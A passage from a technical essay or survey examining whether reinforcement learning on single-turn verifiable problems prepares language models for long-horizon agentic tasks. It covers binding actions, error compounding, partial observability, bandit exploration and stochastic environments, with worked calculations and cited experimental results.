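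Whether an action really has an undo button is often unclear. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A sent payment fails the second condition because the money comes back only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. A public message fails the third as soon as somebody reads it, even if the agent later deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish restoring a state from compensating for its loss. A refund compensates the buyer but doesn't undo any deadline missed in the meantime.

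For the purposes of this debate, an action is *reversible* if the agent can restore the earlier situation at little cost. It is *binding* if the agent cannot, and if the action changes what the agent can still achieve. A wrong line of scratch work is not binding in this sense. The token-level MDP has no action that deletes a token, but the model can write a correction underneath, and the checker looks only at the final answer. The binding action is the submission. (A long detour can become binding too, if it uses up the token limit.)

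The order of actions matters more when some of them are binding. Wang and colleagues describe a database agent that deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, so the data can't be restored when the transfer fails. Either operation would have been harmless at the right time. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the harm from an early irreversible mistake includes the loss of every later option it rules out.

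The bandit reduction can still apply to a task with binding actions. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner is binding, but a player can still plan the whole puzzle in advance. The model could likewise plan the seven-period budget in advance once it had inspected the items. However, a binding action removes the chance to correct a mistake later, and the value of that chance grows quickly with the number of turns.

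### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each turn right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task. The probability of 100 turns without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round and ask how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

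H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate s of 50%, an agent that is 99% reliable per step can complete 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete 693. On a test with one step per problem, this tenfold difference would appear as a gain of 0.9 percentage points. This is a reason to distrust short tests near their ceiling, even when every step is trivial.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Its rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per turn, and its chance of completing 100 turns rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Repairing errors therefore helps as much here as making a tenth as many, but the agent can repair only reversible errors.

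The first calculation assumes that the agent is equally reliable at every step, that its errors are independent, and that it never corrects itself. The second drops the last assumption, but adds that corrections take no extra turns and work equally well whatever has gone wrong before. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and some departures from them would raise the results while others would lower them.

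Reliability may decline as the episode goes on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models an error rate that rises linearly from a starting value with the number of steps. If the rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 turns, the chance of an error-free run is about 13%, compared with 37% if the rate stays at 1%.

Errors may also cluster in particular tasks, which raises the share of tasks completed at a given average error rate. An agent that makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and errs on 10% of turns in the tenth again averages 1% per turn, but it completes about 90% of the tasks. Predicting success on long tasks therefore requires knowing how errors are distributed, as well as the per-turn average.

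Finally, one error may make the next more likely, and *The Deterministic Horizon* reports measuring this effect. If a single error already ruins the task, later turns don't matter, so the 37% holds as long as the 99% refers to turns with no earlier mistakes. The 90% is less robust because it assumes that an agent is as reliable just after a mistake as it is otherwise.

### Following a plan for 100 turns

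Sinha and colleagues tested this last point with a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The sequence of words is the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

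Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters took the test without being allowed to reason in writing first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, so the model's accuracy must have dropped after its near-perfect start.

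To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context contributes to the decline. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and greater model size did not reduce this effect. Sinha and colleagues call it *self-conditioning*. They argue that it occurs because a language model learns to continue a text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

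Reasoning models did not show the effect. When Qwen3 models could think before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals. They could ignore these totals because every word was still in the conversation, so they could work out the sum again from scratch. An agent that has already spent its budget cannot ignore its earlier decisions in this way.

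Telling models to check their earlier work was less effective. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled their context and they collapsed sooner. The reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a Gemma model only the most recent turns worked better, though this approach suits tasks where the last total contains everything needed for the next step.

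Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list of words in one turn and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six words. R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, mostly on checkable problems, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, and Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 432. These were the leading models of 2025, so the figures are now dated. The comparison between V3 and R1 still bears on the claim about teaching, because it suggests that training on one-turn problems can improve long execution. However, part of the gain comes from writing out the working, which also helped models without such training. The test also has only one turn, so it measures length in tokens rather than turns.

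### Failures that compounding cannot explain

Wang and colleagues varied task length in four more realistic settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks grew longer, success held roughly steady or slipped a little at first, then collapsed. If the error rate per step had been constant, success would have fallen by the same proportion with each added step.

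In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a robot agent reliably moves a single coloured cube but fails completely when the task takes three steps in sequence. Even with 90% reliability per step, it should succeed 73% of the time, so combining the steps must add difficulty. The researchers attribute much of this difficulty to poor division of the task into parts and to forgotten constraints. They used a language model to label the failures, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's, but the comparison covered only 40 attempts. Joining tasks makes them more complicated as well as longer, so the experiment cannot show that length alone caused the collapse.

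In data analysis, an early mistake can carry over into later steps. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), errors specific to long interactions ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. In the largest group of these errors, the model did the current step correctly but started from a wrong intermediate result. Failures to recall earlier information were less common. An analyst could in principle reverse most of these mistakes by recomputing the intermediate result, but the models had not noticed them.

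These problems can arise even without randomness. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examined deterministic environments and found that agents choosing the best-looking next step went wrong early and rarely recovered. Agents that compared the later consequences of their options stayed on course longer and recovered more consistently from mistakes.

More thinking at the moment of decision may not be enough to foresee those consequences. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on forks in long tasks, points where the better option becomes clear only in later work. Accuracy fell when that work was further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna gained 2.2. Both models already reasoned longest about the hardest forks. Reasoning eliminated self-conditioning in the running-sum task, where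 the right next step was always clear, but it helped much less with choosing between steps.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks, but how much worse depends partly on the harness. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each mechanical stage has to lead to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones, but its performance stayed comparatively stable when it worked through the coding tool Codex CLI.

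### Code repair: many turns, little commitment

Repairing a program over several turns looks like a clear case of sequential decision-making. The model writes a program, the environment runs some tests and reports a failure, and the model tries again. Each attempt depends on the previous ones, and the reward for a correct program may come only after several turns. The obvious way to train for this is to run whole episodes and reward the outcome.

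In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use single turns instead of whole episodes for the main training. They first have a reference model make attempts of up to three turns at each problem. They then keep the attempts that contain at least one correct program, discard the easiest problems, and split each remaining attempt into turns. The model being trained receives a partial conversation from one of these attempts and writes only the next program. Its reward is the share of hidden tests that this program passes, and GRPO is used to update the model from these rewards. Each turn is thus a contextual bandit problem, with the conversation so far as the context, and training never takes into account how a program affects later turns.

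The method nevertheless does well over several turns. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, it raised the share of problems solved at the last turn tested from 32.3% to 38.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 22.7% to 31.7% for a distilled version of R1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by this method and by two that train on whole episodes, using results that *Beyond Binary* (2026) reported for the same Qwen model. Unlike plain GRPO, VeRPO gives credit for partial success.

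| Training method | First attempt | Turn 3, counting the first attempt as turn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on whole episodes | 28.4 | 30.5 |
| VeRPO on whole episodes | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| Cobalt | 26.8 | 34.9 |

Cobalt starts behind both methods that trained on revision as a sequence and finishes ahead of them, so it gains more from revision. The methods used different training problems and settings, and Chen, Chen and colleagues decline to treat the comparison as controlled. The comparison is reasonable evidence that training one turn at a time is competitive here, but weak evidence that it is better.

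Their reason for expecting this to work comes from *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025), which describes code generation as *one-step recoverable*. Whether a program is correct depends only on the problem, not on earlier drafts. A perfect programmer could therefore write a correct program in the next turn however bad the drafts so far, so a bad draft wastes at most the turn it took.

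The total loss from errors grows faster with the number of turns when a model can't recover from them. A model that errs with probability ε on each of T turns makes about εT errors. If each error loses at most one turn's reward, the total loss grows in proportion to εT. If an error can spoil all the turns after it, each one can lose up to T turns' reward, and the total loss can grow in proportion to εT². Over 100 turns, the loss can therefore be up to 100 times larger than if the model could recover.

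The formal definition uses A\*(s, a), the advantage of action a in state s under the best possible policy. In Cobalt's version, a task is one-step recoverable if A\* never falls below −1. This condition separates tasks only when every turn can earn a reward. If an episode earns a single 0 or 1 at the end, no action can lower the expected reward by more than 1, so a payment task meets the definition just as a programming task does. The argument about programs is therefore more useful than the inequality. A perfect programmer is just as likely to succeed on the next draft after a bad one, but a payment to the wrong account leaves less money for every later decision.

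Chen, Chen and colleagues sorted 250 problems by how often the reference model's attempts included a correct program. On problems where fewer than a quarter of attempts did, Cobalt raised accuracy only from 2.1% to 7.9%. Where between a quarter and a half did, it raised accuracy from 30.1% to 57.4%. For a perfect programmer, the task is equally recoverable in both groups, but the model had many more successes to learn from in the second.

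All six models in the experiment, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the turns when the environment reported failures on tests with deliberately wrong expected outputs. They changed correct programs to satisfy the false reports. This mistake was reversible, because the earlier program was still in the conversation and the models could submit it again, but they often did not.

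Code repair thus has several turns and a history that influences the model, but hardly any binding actions before the final submission. A benchmark made of such tasks could have a horizon of 50 and still give little practice in allocating a shared budget. This conclusion applies only to the repair loop, since other code work does include binding actions, such as deleting data or releasing software to users. Turns within the loop are still linked in one way, because a draft that fails every test can help later turns by revealing how the model has misread the problem, but Cobalt's reward gives no credit for that help.

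## Partial observability: acting to find out

Some actions help only by giving the agent information, such as writing a draft that fails its tests but clarifies the task. They are useful only when part of the situation is hidden. Berseth says the usual benchmarks have no partial observability, which would mean they never require such actions.

### Two doors and a probe

An agent that can't see the whole state can keep a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state in light of everything the agent has seen and done. In a survey of reinforcement-learning environments, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, name this and networks with memory as ways to infer hidden variables from past observations. If the hidden state s stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after action a and observation o:

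b′(s) ∝ P(o | s, a) × b(s)

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

The *value of information* of an observation is the expected reward of the best choice after seeing it, minus the expected reward of the best choice without it:

VOI = E_o [ max_a E(r | a, o) ] − max_a E(r | a)

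An observation is worth making if the value of its information exceeds what the agent gives up to get it. That value is zero when no possible result would change the agent's choice.

Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. An agent that opens a door at once can expect a reward of 0.5. If it first uses a probe that always identifies the right door but subtracts 0.1 from its reward, it can expect 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The information from the probe adds 0.5 to the expected reward, which is more than the 0.1 penalty.

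If the probe is right only 80% of the time, probing once and following the result yields an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A second such probe agrees with the first 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the agent's belief in that door then rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%. In the other 32% of cases the probes disagree, and the belief falls back to 50%. The agent finds the prize with probability 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as with one probe, but two probes reduce its reward by 0.2, so its expected reward is only 0.6. The second probe adds no accuracy because neither result gives the agent a reason to switch doors.

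With a smaller penalty per probe, a second probe can be worth making because it may lead to a third. If each probe subtracts 0.02 from the reward, stopping after one yields an expected 0.78. An agent that makes two, and a third only if the first two disagree, finds the prize 89.6% of the time with an average total penalty of 0.046, for an expected 0.85. The second probe looks worthless by itself, so the agent has to plan several observations ahead to see its value.

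The argument that turned Sokoban into a contextual bandit doesn't work for the door problem. With the perfect probe, nothing random happens once the prize is in place, yet the agent cannot write out its actions in advance. The fixed plan "probe, then open the left door" is worth only 0.4, less than guessing. The agent needs a plan that branches on what it sees.

A model solving a fully stated math problem never has to choose between gathering more information and guessing. In one GSM8K problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model may be unsure of its arithmetic, but the prompt contains every relevant fact, and none of the model's actions can bring in a fact from outside.

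### When the facts arrive one at a time

It is easy to hide part of the snowball problem from a model. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into five pieces. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, opens by asking how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more piece per turn. A model that has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, but not that some melt, may answer three hours.

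Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions into pieces and revealed them over the course of a conversation. The instructions came from six kinds of task, including code, database queries and GSM8K problems. Across more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording accounts for little of the drop. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5% on the original GSM8K problems, 92.9% on the lists and 67.3% in conversation. Both reasoning models in the study, R1 and o3, lost about as much as the others.

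Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers compared the 90th and 10th percentile scores across ten runs. The 90th percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Models tended to propose complete solutions early, filling the gaps with assumptions that they kept even after the facts arrived.

This tests how a model revises its beliefs, but only slightly tests how it decides what to find out. The simulated user reveals the next piece whether or not the model asks for it, so asking gains the model little. A model that replied "go on" at every turn would still receive the whole problem. Missing information also doesn't fully explain the lower scores. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.0 to 59.1, and when the user restated every fact in one last message, the score recovered only to 76.6.

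Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, while the older GPT-4o lost 0.193 under the same conditions. The loss shrank by less than a third from GPT-4o to Luna. The problem also appears when a system can search for documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), Luna had the highest scores with both full and split questions, but splitting the questions still lowered its score by 5.4 points on average.

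Li and colleagues also came close to testing the "go on" strategy. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks marked right or wrong, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. It helped most on tasks that involve calling software tools and hurt on code, presumably because early drafts of a program contain useful work. Waiting to answer until all the information has arrived therefore doesn't help on every kind of task.

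### Choosing what to ask

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AR-Bench, a benchmark in which the model gets the missing facts only by asking for them. It has three games of 25 rounds each. The model questions five suspects to find a murderer, asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, or guesses a secret four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess at the number, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

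The number game is a clear example of a POMDP. There are 5,040 possible secrets at the start, and the correct belief always gives equal probability to each secret that fits the feedback so far. A good guess will produce feedback that rules out many of them, even if the guess itself is unlikely to be right. Seven well-chosen guesses are always enough to find the number. GPT-4o found it in 35% of games, and giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds instead of 25 raised its success rate only from 8% to 18%.

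The models did poorly partly because of the questions they asked. They repeated guesses containing digits they could have ruled out, and they asked suspects whether they had noticed "anything unusual". Progress slowed as the games went on. But in 61% of the number games that GPT-4o lost, it had misread the feedback and so failed to update its belief correctly. Better deduction would help with that, and mathematics problems do exercise deduction. Undergraduates did far better than GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only one, QwQ-32B, was a reasoning model, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

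The more recent *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.2 in the role of a cancer specialist, using an environment built from the records of 950 patients. The agent starts with a one-line summary, has five turns to request facts from the record, and must then recommend a first treatment. Its requests reveal facts without changing the patient. They are imperfect probes because the system returns the closest entry it can find, even if the record lacks the requested fact. A language model grades the information gathering, treatment and reasoning from 0 to 5 each, and marks the agent down for deciding too soon or investigating too much.

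Four oncologists worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules. They scored 3.00 for information gathering with 9.4 requests per case, while GPT-5.2 scored 2.97 but made 37.8 requests per case. The agent can put several requests into one turn, so the extra ones carry little penalty here, but they would matter if each were a blood test or a scan.

The researchers also trained small models in this environment, using GRPO and a variant that normalizes the three grades separately. With the variant, Llama-3.1-8B's information score on 142 test cases rose from 2.12 to 2.95, close to GPT-5.2's 2.98. On the 34 cases that the oncologists saw, it averaged 11.3 requests per case. Its overall reward rose from 0.339 to 0.609, above GPT-5.2's 0.512, mostly because it chose treatments closer to those in the records. GPT-5.2 had no training on this task, while Llama trained on the test's grading scheme.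 Each configuration had only one training run. The experiment still shows that reinforcement learning can improve how a model gathers facts when the reward depends on it.

### Training models to explore

The requests in the cancer environment only provide information. In a *multi-armed bandit*, each action both provides information and earns a reward. The agent has a fixed number of pulls to spend on several slot machines, or arms, with different average payouts that it doesn't know. It can pull the same arms repeatedly, unlike in the one-decision contextual bandit, and their hidden averages make the task a POMDP. A *greedy* agent always pulls the arm with the best record so far, and may never discover a better one.

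A standard remedy is the Upper Confidence Bound rule (UCB), which picks the arm with the highest value of

Q + C √(ln t / N)

where Q is the arm's average payout so far, N is how often the agent has pulled it, t is the total number of pulls and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for arms with little evidence. Suppose arm A keeps averaging 0.6, while arm B paid nothing on its only pull. With C at 0.5, UCB leaves B alone at first. After 15 pulls in total, B's value has grown to 0.823 and A's has shrunk to 0.820, so B gets another chance. A greedy agent would never return to it.

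*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemma2 models on such tasks. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of the arms, and those with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. They mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls. The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever action was most frequent in its history, even when that action gave low rewards. The largest model mostly avoided this but was still greedy.

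Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations but chose that arm in only about 21% of its decisions. In 58%, it chose the best of the arms it had already tried. They call this the *knowing-doing gap*. A model's ability to solve a problem on paper may not predict how it will act when it faces the same problem.

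Reinforcement learning on bandits narrowed these gaps. After training on rewards from the environment, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models both had lower *regret* on new bandits, meaning that they lost less reward compared with always pulling the best arm. The smaller model also tried 12% more of the arms. It still explored too little, and a bonus of 1 during training for each untried arm it pulled raised the share of arms it tried from 50% to 70%. Making the models try every arm at the start also helped a great deal, which suggests that they could use the information once they had it but did not explore enough to get it.

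The same training worked in tic-tac-toe, where the 2-billion-parameter model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a near-perfect opponent, the model went from losing almost every game to drawing. The whole board is visible, so these results are evidence about learning to act over several turns, not about exploration.

A model can score well on bandit problems even if it explores poorly. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on episodes of 50 pulls and tested them on episodes of 300. The prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and the arm's average payout, so the harness handled much of the belief tracking. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 test episodes with five arms.

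| Policy | Pulls on the best arm (%) | Episodes that abandoned the best arm by pull 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 71.7 | 25.0 |
| UCB | 80.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen before training | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned to copy UCB | 81.3 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on payouts | 79.8 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on regret | 81.1 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7 | 9.4 |

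All four kinds of training brought the model close to UCB or above it. The improvement held in episodes six times as long as those in training and largely carried over to a different kind of payout. But the trained models sometimes permanently stopped pulling the best arm, though the counts are small (9.4% is six episodes out of 64, and UCB's 4.7% is three). The untrained model never did this, but it kept spreading its pulls over inferior arms.

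The best-scoring model's written reasoning shows how it could abandon an arm. In 98% of cases, the reasoning mentioned a rule like UCB but with ln(N + 1) in place of ln t. An arm's bonus then depends only on how often the model has pulled that arm, so it doesn't grow between pulls. In the earlier example, arm B's value would stay at 0.416, below A's 0.6, and the model would never pull B again. This is a reasonable risk in a short episode, where there is little time left to benefit from a discovery, but it becomes a worse one as the episode gets longer. Chen and colleagues blame the training signal, in which the many pulls that reward the model for exploiting what it knows outweigh the few that teach it to explore.

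### Does every new problem hide something?

An agent trained on a limited set of problems must later act on new ones without knowing exactly what they require. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that this uncertainty makes even a fully visible task partially observable. This is a serious theoretical objection to the claim that written problems contain no hidden information.

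Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. In every zoo, it can read a map that shows where they are, or peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to rely on them. In a new zoo it may misread the map, so it can't be sure where the otters are even though the map shows their location. If it misreads new maps more than 5% of the time, peeking would work better.

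Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the agent's belief about which MDP, M, it is in. Each new episode draws an M from this distribution. The agent sees the state within M but not which MDP M is. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP* because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If the agent's initial assumptions are sound, its expected reward on new problems equals its expected reward in this POMDP. The best policy for the POMDP generally needs memory, and a policy that is optimal for one of the possible MDPs can do arbitrarily badly in it.

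They illustrate this with an image-labelling task in which the agent keeps guessing until it is right and loses 1 point for each wrong guess. Suppose it has 20 guesses and gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that always repeats the most likely label loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. An agent that rules out each wrong label and tries the next most likely one loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points on average. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to repeat the most likely label, because its first guess was always right on the training images.

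*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mathematical reasoning. It treats each candidate answer as a hypothesis that the model is in the MDP where that answer earns the reward. On this view, a model that tries an approach, finds a fault and goes back is eliminating hypotheses. *Bayes-adaptive* reinforcement learning means choosing actions to maximize expected reward under a belief about the MDP that changes with the evidence. A training method based on it outperformed GRPO on several mathematics benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens.

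They also prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than the best policy that ignores its history. Their proof uses a branching tree that ends in four equally likely answers. A fixed policy goes to one of them and is right a quarter of the time. An adaptive policy tries the answers in turn until it earns the reward, so it always succeeds eventually. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of answers and halves the fixed policy's chance of success.

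The proof depends on the agent getting feedback from the environment when an answer is wrong. The image-labelling task provides this feedback, as do failed tests in a code-repair loop, but a mathematics problem with a single submission does not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is unavailable at test time, so the trained model has to judge from its own text whether an approach is failing. That skill may be useful, but the exponential advantage applies to an agent that can keep submitting answers until one is accepted.

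The objection is right that "no partial observability" is too strong a claim. A model facing an unfamiliar problem is uncertain, and it can reduce its uncertainty by working on the problem. Substituting a candidate solution back into an equation resembles a probe, since it uses tokens and may change the model's answer. Deciding whether to check once more has the same form as the choice about the doors, and training on mathematics can improve how a model makes that decision.

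But thinking cannot replace the probe itself, because it brings in no facts from outside. If x is the prompt, z everything the model writes to itself, and d the door with the prize, then

P(d | x, z) = P(d | x)

and the belief stays at 0.5 however long the model thinks. In the snowball problem, by contrast, x determines the answer, and a perfect reasoner would be certain of it after reading the prompt. More thought can bring a weaker reasoner closer to that certainty. What a written problem hides from a model is the consequences of facts it already has, whereas the doors hide a fact.

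The zookeeper example even lends some support to the criticism. The zookeeper learned to rely on the map because peeking never helped in the zoos where it trained. A model trained only on complete problems is in a similar position, because thinking harder is always enough and asking a question is never rewarded. It might therefore learn to answer when it should ask. Laban and colleagues observed early guesses that fit this account, but models without such training made them too, so the experiment cannot show that training on complete problems was the cause.

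## Stochastic dynamics: plans, contingencies and luck

In the door problem, the prize is already in place when the agent arrives. Other facts, such as whether an accident will close the bridge in ten minutes, are not yet settled when the agent starts to act. Berseth says that transitions in the usual benchmarks are fully deterministic, so a model never has to deal with chance events while it is acting. This is true of problems with a fixed checker, but many interactive tasks are also deterministic.

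### Two sources of randomness

When a model's attempts at the same math problem earn different scores, all of the variation comes from how the model samples its tokens, because a fixed checker always gives the same answer the same score.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make this separation exact by moving the randomness out of the model. They draw a random number for every possible token at every position in the answer. At each position, the model adds these numbers to its own scores for the tokens and picks the token with the highest total. If the numbers come from a suitable distribution, each answer turns up exactly as often as under ordinary sampling. But the answer y is now a fixed function of the prompt x, the noise ξ and the model h:

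y = g(x, ξ; h)

In an interactive task with random transitions, the episode τ also depends on a second set of random numbers, η, which belongs to the environment:

τ = G(x, ξ, η; h)

According to Zhu and colleagues, most practical RLVR settings are deterministic and so have no η. Their examples are mathematics with a symbolic checker and code run against deterministic tests.

Training can affect ξ but not η. If a model happens to try a clever substitution and it works, training can make that substitution more probable, but it can't make a coin more likely to land heads.

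The formula also shows that randomness and partial observability are closely related. If someone draws η before the episode and hides it from the agent, the environment is deterministic with a hidden state. To a player who can't peek, a coin already tossed and covered is the same as one still to be tossed. Berseth's complaints about missing randomness and missing partial observability therefore overlap.

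### When a fixed plan is enough

A *fixed plan* lists every action in advance, while a *reactive policy* chooses each action after seeing the previous result. If the starting state and the rules are known and the transitions are deterministic, as in Sokoban, the best fixed plan is as good as any reactive policy, because one can work out in advance every action the policy would take. A policy that randomizes its actions is a mixture of fixed plans, and the best of those plans does at least as well as their average.

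This argument fails if the environment includes even one coin toss. Suppose an agent steps forward, sees the result of a fair coin toss, and wins if it turns left after heads or right after tails. The fixed plans "forward, left" and "forward, right" each win half the time, while a reactive policy, which chooses the turn after seeing the coin, always wins. With ten such tosses in a row, a fixed plan succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, however long the agent plans beforehand, while a reactive policy still succeeds every time.

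The agent could also write out a reactive policy in advance as a conditional plan, such as "forward, then left if heads and right if tails". A program is a plan of this kind, because a function has to handle inputs that its author hasn't seen. Code problems therefore exercise one part of planning for contingencies, even though nothing unpredictable happens while the model writes its answer.

A benchmark can contain a lot of randomness without testing whether an agent can respond to it. An agent needs to respond to a random outcome only if it sees the outcome in time to act on it and the outcome changes the best action. A random event after the agent's last move, for example, only makes the score noisier.

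Atari researchers had the opposite problem. The Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play Atari games, was originally deterministic, and an algorithm called the Brute exploited this by memorizing sequences of actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that scores in a deterministic environment don't distinguish brittle memorization from a robust reactive policy. It proposes *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

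According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), which set the chance of a repeat at 25%, sticky actions drastically affected the memorizing algorithm but did not hurt more robust ones such as DQN, a standard method that learns how valuable each action is. *Dopamine* (2018), however, found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and its successor Rainbow, though Rainbow remained ahead.

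Determinism is less of a problem in mathematics benchmarks than in games. A memorized sequence of moves will always work in a game that unfolds the same way every time, but a new mathematics problem needs a new answer. A good score on problems the model has not already seen shows that it can construct a plan, but not that it can revise one.

### Luck in the comparison

Randomness in the environment also affects training, because GRPO learns by comparing rollouts. Suppose one action succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and a trainer compares one trial of each. Only the better action succeeds in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of such pairs, and only the worse one in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the other half, both succeed or both fail, and the comparison gives no training signal. So 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of the pairs with different outcomes favor the worse action.

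When the worse action wins a pair, the update moves the model in the wrong direction. But the better action still gains on average, because it wins 30% of all pairs and loses 20%. Its expected lead is 0.1 successes per pair, the difference between the two success rates. Luck adds variance to the update but does not by itself reverse its expected direction.

Because of the extra variance, it can take many trials to tell which action is better. Over 100 pairs of trials, the better action's expected lead is 10 successes, with a standard deviation of 7, so the worse action will still be ahead about one time in fifteen. If each action always had the same result, one trial of each would be enough.

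A trainer can remove some of this noise by running both rollouts under the same random conditions. Suppose the worse action succeeds only in conditions where the better one would too. Then only the better action succeeds in 10% of the pairs, and both actions get the same result in the rest.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) tested this idea on models that use software tools, with randomness from unreliable graders and failing tools. Sharing the randomness improved the comparison of rewards within groups and reduced the variance of the updates at the sampled checkpoints, though the paper also gives a case where sharing increases the variance. The effect on learning was weaker. Final results on noisy tests favored sharing when tools failed, but the study met neither of its two main preregistered criteria for learning.

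### When dividing by the standard deviation misleads

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO never gives a success a negative advantage or a failure a positive one, so an action that succeeds more often still gets a higher advantage on average. With graded rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can reverse the expected update.

Suppose a laboratory experiment succeeds 80% of the time, and a model must predict that probability. In a group of two answers, one predicts 80% and the other 90%. Each answer's reward is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. When the experiment succeeds, the 90% prediction scores higher by 0.118. When it fails, the 80% prediction scores higher by 0.693. On average, the accurate prediction scores higher by 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 = 0.044.

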